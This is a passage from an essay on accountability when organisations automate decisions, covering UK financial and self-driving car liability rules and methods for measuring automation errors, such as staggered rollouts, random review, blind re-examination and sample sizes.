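The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) applies this to AI agents that move money or make investments. According to Infosecurity Magazine, managers must take reasonable steps to understand the risks and provide effective oversight, and the FCA can fine, ban or prosecute those who break existing rules. Buying an agent doesn't shift responsibility to the supplier. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* adds that firms should work out what a customer's own AI agent is allowed to do and whether to accept its payment instructions.

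In September 2026 the FCA fined and banned two former managers of Vector Wealth, a firm that a disqualified director had secretly run. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Regulatory Fronting, Change In Control And The SMCR* (2026) concludes that managers remain responsible even if somebody else takes control in practice, and even if they never understood their responsibilities. The case didn't involve AI, but a manager who lets an AI agent run a department could expect to be held responsible under the same regime. Vector was an easy case, though, because one of the managers had been dishonest.

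It is harder to hold a careful manager responsible. If an agent does something that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, its manager may have taken every reasonable step, and Matthias's gap reopens for that individual, although the firm is still accountable. The regime is expected to come under growing pressure as AI starts to act by itself, according to an FCA review led by Sheldon Mills (Freshfields, 2026). Earlier, in January 2026, a parliamentary committee criticised the regulators' "wait-and-see" approach and asked the FCA to spell out by the end of the year the level of accountability it expected (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

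Meanwhile, the regulators want to lighten the regime. Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026) describes a proposal to abolish certification, which requires firms to vouch for the fitness of certain staff below senior managers, including those who approve trading algorithms before use. These staff would still have to follow the conduct rules, and firms would still have to make sure they were competent. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers and Certification Regime* notes that the regime also leaves out payments firms. Yet the FCA expects agents to move money, among other things.

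Customers need a way to appeal decisions, and records to support the appeal, because fining a manager doesn't return their money or reopen a refused claim. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA found firms that had introduced AI before deciding who would govern it. Some had no clear route for challenging decisions, and others had gaps in their documentation that would make an audit difficult.

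### The company as driver

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may legally drive itself on British roads only if the government has authorised it and a company has taken responsibility for how it drives. This resembles the senior managers regime in finance, except that the responsible party is a company rather than an individual. If the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution, and the company faces regulatory action, such as fines or the loss of its authorisation. Companies and their managers can commit a crime by withholding safety information from regulators or giving them false information. The government had planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

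The person in the driver's seat still has to take over when the car signals, and loses the immunity if they don't do so in time. People can therefore still dispute whether the driver had enough time, but only for the handover. The immunity wouldn't have helped Vasquez, because her car was still being tested with a safety driver and had no such authorisation.

Under the Act, if a car kills somebody through a fault that no individual could have prevented, the company may lose its licence, but nobody goes to prison. Some bereaved families will find that inadequate, though punishing an employee who happened to be closest wouldn't be better.

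### Paying without fault

Under strict liability, a victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A new EU directive extends this rule to software, including AI, in products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and, in some complex cases, may presume that the product was defective. Under a 2018 British law, a self-driving car's insurer compensates crash victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

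This suits crashes, where the victim knows about the injury and the loss is large enough to justify a claim. It helps people much less when a program wrongly refuses them a loan or a benefit. The EU directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. A refused applicant may also never learn that a program was involved.

Small losses spread over many people are the hardest to deal with. If an insurer's program wrongly refuses 100,000 claims of $50 each, the insurer keeps $5 million, but no patient has enough at stake to pay a lawyer. Group lawsuits help if a lawyer can show that the claims all went wrong in the same way. Chiodo and colleagues look to British asbestos cases in which several employers had exposed workers to asbestos and nobody could prove whose fibres had caused their cancer. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer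 pay in proportion to its share of the exposure. That approach could divide a loss between a software supplier and the agency that used the program. But Parliament reversed the ruling for that cancer within months, because workers whose former employers had gone bankrupt would have lost part of their compensation. An applicant would face the same risk if the supplier of a faulty program had closed down.

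## How to study the choice to automate and its results

Robodebt is one of the few cases where outsiders can trace an automated decision from the officials who devised it to the people who paid for its mistakes. That is possible because a royal commission could demand documents and question ministers under oath. Most automation never gets such an inquiry, so a researcher has to find three things separately:

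1. who removed the person from the decision, when, and why
2. how the decisions changed, counting each kind of error
3. who answered for the errors

Organisations usually keep their reasons for automating in a budget file or a supplier's contract, the decisions in a case database, and the settlements with their lawyers. A researcher who sees only one or two of these records can be misled. Suppose an agency's wrongful refusals rise from 2% to 3% in the year it drops human review. If it dropped the review because a recession had doubled its applications, the recession may have caused some of the increase. An agency that never has to compensate anyone may report few errors because it doesn't look for them.

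### What the public records contain

US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 agencies and puts the growth at 69%. Some of the growth probably reflects better reporting. NASA went from about 18 entries to 425, based on figures from FedScoop.

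OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lists the questions agencies must answer about their AI systems, including what problem each is meant to solve, what it produces, when it started and whether a supplier built it. For high-impact systems already in use, agencies also state whether they tested the system, whether it has a fail-safe and whether people can appeal. The questions don't cover who chose to automate, when a person stopped checking the decisions, or how often the system is wrong. The start date doesn't show when the checking stopped, because staff may keep checking a system's output for years.

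Agencies also leave many of the existing questions blank. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required risk-management information. It also found that 32 uses had lost their high-risk label since 2024. In more than half of these cases, the agency said the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision, the phrase at issue in the Homeland Security dispute. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. An AI inventory might also have missed Robodebt, because its averaging could be done in a spreadsheet.

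Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers far fewer systems than the US inventory, but in more depth. It became mandatory for central government departments and their associated public bodies in 2025, and they had published 125 records by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* explains that each record has a plain summary for the public and a detailed part for experts. The detailed part names a senior owner and describes the process the tool replaced, so it is a better source than the US inventory on who is responsible. But the owner may not have chosen the tool, and the record needn't include the date staff stopped checking cases or the share of decisions that proved wrong.

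Researchers can sometimes recover a missing date by comparing old versions of a public statement. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes a project that compares versions of Australian agencies' statements about their use of AI. If a promise that an officer reads every case disappears between the March and June versions, a researcher knows roughly which months to ask about, though the practice may have changed well before the wording did.

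US crash reports contain more information about results. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires certain companies to report crashes that happen while automated driving is on or within 30 seconds of its use. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) counts 1,493 separate crashes of vehicles at level 3 or above from July 2021 to June 2025. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimates that companies will now report about 5,425 crashes a year at level 3 or above, plus 3,704 involving level 2 systems.

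These reports show whether a safety driver was in the car. Cars without one accounted for 5% of reported light-vehicle crashes in 2021 and 89% in the first half of 2025, mostly because companies had put more driverless cars on the road. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that companies don't have to give their mileage, so researchers can't use the reports to correct for this growth. The reports also don't identify who at the company decided to take the driver out.

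Even per mile, comparisons with human drivers can mislead if the crash counts include different kinds of crashes. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles, or one every 55,000 miles, against one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. But companies must report some minor collisions that nobody would report to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used written accounts of driverless vehicle crashes to judge which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the level 4 crashes qualified or possibly qualified. If that share held for Tesla, only two of its nine crashes would count, or one every 250,000 miles. That is still twice the human rate, but two crashes are far too few to rule out chance.

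Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They relied partly on mileage data from Waymo, and they warn that reading every crash account by hand will become impractical as the number of crashes grows.

Incident databases cover many more kinds of failure. The AI Incident Database, which indexes reports of harms and near-harms, had reached incident number 1828 by mid-November 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new incident numbers from May to July. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, draws on news articles and listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November. The totals differ tenfold because the two databases collect and define incidents differently, so neither total measures how often AI fails.

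These databases are useful for finding cases to study, but many entries, such as romance scams with cloned voices, don't involve an organisation removing a person from its decisions. The databases also don't count the decisions that went right, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. They are likely to miss small errors, such as a wrongly refused $50 claim, because these rarely make the news.

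Some organisations may have no error rate to publish. Legal 500 reports that in the 2026 survey of British financial firms, controls on data risks before deployment were more common than monitoring afterwards.

### Four study designs

**Staggered introduction.** Large organisations often automate some offices before others, and the later offices show what might have happened without the change. Suppose errors rise from 2% to 3.4% in the offices that switched, and from 2% to 2.4% in those that didn't. The estimated effect is

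(3.4 − 2) − (2.4 − 2) = 1 percentage point.

This design shows how an office's results changed when it adopted the new system. Indiana, for example, awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract in 2006 to automate welfare caseworkers' work, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. Websites and call centres replaced meetings with local staff. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) studied the effects using the fact that IBM processed applications for only two-thirds of the state's counties. One year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15% in food assistance, 24% in cash assistance and 4% in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, according to the paper's summary.

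The estimate depends on the assumption that enrolment in both groups of counties would otherwise have followed the same path. The 2008 recession could have broken that assumption by hitting some counties harder than others. The counties also went through several changes at once. Wu's *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being* lists a zero-tolerance policy for errors, a requirement that people resubmit all their documents, and long phone waits. The study therefore measures their combined effect, and a state that removed caseworkers without the zero-tolerance policy might see a smaller drop in enrolment.

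Indiana is also a rare case where a researcher can find out who was held responsible. The state cancelled its contract with IBM in 2009, and in 2017 a judge ordered the company to pay $78 million in damages, which went to the state and not to the families who had lost benefits.

Researchers can study the effect of human review by comparing cases just above and just below the threshold for automatic decisions. If a program approves loans with a score of 700 or more and sends the rest to an officer, applicants who score 699 and 701 are almost alike except that an officer reads only the 699 applicant's file. Comparing them shows how the officer's review affects borderline cases, but gives little evidence about its effect on applicants who score 500.

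The comparison fails if people can choose their side of the line. The US Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, used to require a person to assess borrowers with a credit score below 620 if their debt payments exceeded 43% of their income. A borrower could avoid this by asking for a slightly smaller loan, so borrowers just under 43% weren't comparable to those just over it. In 2016 the agency let an algorithm assess these borrowers. *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* (Wallace, 2024) summarises this change while commenting on a study of it.

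*Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, by Gao, Yi and Zhang, uses the size of such crowding to estimate how strongly a limit affects borrowers. Gao and colleagues found that lending to the affected borrowers grew considerably after the change, while default risk hardly changed among borrowers who looked similar in the data. This partly solves the problem of unseen outcomes, because some people whom a human underwriter would have refused now got loans, and the lender could see whether they repaid. But the method requires an estimate of how many borrowers would have been near the limit without the rule, and a wrong estimate would distort the result.

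**Random assignment.** An organisation can choose at random which cases a person reviews. Apart from the review, the two groups of cases then differ only by chance, so this is the best way to find out whether the review changes the results.

Trials that randomly drop human review of benefit or loan decisions are hard to find, but medicine has a close equivalent. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, two radiologists read each woman's scans in one group. In the other, an AI system rated the risk of cancer, and usually only one radiologist read the low-risk scans. In early results from 2023, covering about 80,000 women, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI. In the final results from 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were found between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, so the lighter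 review did not seem to increase the number of dangerous cancers missed.

The trial shows that the new arrangement worked, but not that the second radiologist was useless, because the AI group also had the AI's help. Random assignment isolates the effect of review only if nothing else differs between the groups. A benefits officer who knows which cases are in a trial might also read them more carefully than usual.

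**Blind re-examination.** To learn how often decisions are wrong, an organisation can draw a random sample of finished cases and have experts decide them again without seeing the first decision. The sample should include both approvals and refusals, because experts who knew that every case was a refusal could guess the first decision.

In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a study of randomly sampled refusals by private Medicare insurers. Doctors and coding experts, who were not blind to the insurers' decisions, re-examined 250 refusals of treatment and 250 refusals of payment. They found that 13% of the refused treatments met Medicare's coverage rules and that 18% of the refused payments should have gone through. Unlike appeal rates, these figures include patients who never appealed. But the refusals count as errors only if the reviewers were right and had the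 information available at the time.

Experts also disagree with each other, so two should read at least some of the same files. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two experts independently read incident reports to test whether language models could classify them as consistently as people. If two benefits experts disagree on 5% of files, a measured error rate of 3% may reflect differences in the experts' judgment more than mistakes by the program.

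### How many cases a study needs

Suppose an agency wants to know whether dropping review raises its error rate from 2% to 3%, and assigns cases at random. By convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size (its power) and only a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

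cases. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards. Here the result is

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 3,800.

Smaller rises take far more cases to detect, because the number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the rates. The last row below uses a rise of 0.38 percentage points, at which the four-dollar review just pays for itself.

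| Error rate rises from 2% to | Cases in each group | Time at 10,000 cases a week | Time at 50 cases a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 1,100 | 2 days | 11 months |
| 3% | 3,800 | 6 days | 3 years |
| 2.38% | 23,000 | 5 weeks | 18 years |

A large agency therefore has little excuse for not knowing whether its review works. A small one could pool its cases with those of similar agencies, or settle for detecting only large changes.

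Checking the cases is often harder than collecting them. Someone has to establish which of the 7,600 decisions were wrong, which takes about 1,500 hours at 12 minutes a file. The formula is also valid only if errors are independent. If one faulty rule causes most of them, or one careless reviewer handles half the files, the study needs more cases than the table shows.

### Secrecy, fairness and rare disasters

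NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for the software version, for whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and for the written account of the crash. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from such redacted records. Without the written accounts, outsiders can't sort Tesla's crashes as Teoh and colleagues sorted Waymo's. An independent reader could do it under a duty of confidentiality and publish only the totals, which would reveal little to competitors. Secrecy about the threshold for automatic approval is harder to object to, because a fraudster who knows the threshold can stay just below it, which harms the agency and spoils any study that compares cases on either side.

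Withholding review from people at random is unfair when the agency already knows that review protects them. It is easier to defend when nobody knows whether reviewers fix more errors than they add, or when there are too few reviewers for everyone. An office that can properly check only 100 of its 600 cases an hour can choose the 100 by lot without depriving anyone of a review they were otherwise sure to get. After 38 hours, it would have 3,800 reviewed cases. The office should still let everyone appeal, correct every error the study finds, and stop the study early if one group is clearly doing worse.

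Samples can miss rare disasters. If none of 3,800 unreviewed cases ends in disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,270 (a standard rule divides three by the number of cases to get this upper limit). At that rate, an agency with 10,000 cases a week would have nearly eight disasters a week. Studying near-misses and deliberately testing difficult cases reveals more about rare and serious failures than waiting for harm does, and researchers can use incident databases to choose what to test.

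Systems may also change during a study. A carmaker may update its software several times a year, so a crash rate for the whole year describes no single version. Reporting rules can change too. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, so a fall in the count after that date wouldn't prove that the cars had improved. Researchers can record the version behind each decision and keep assigning cases to both groups throughout the study, so that every update affects both equally. An agency could also make the lottery permanent and send a small random share of its cases to full review every week, to help it notice when an update makes its decisions worse.
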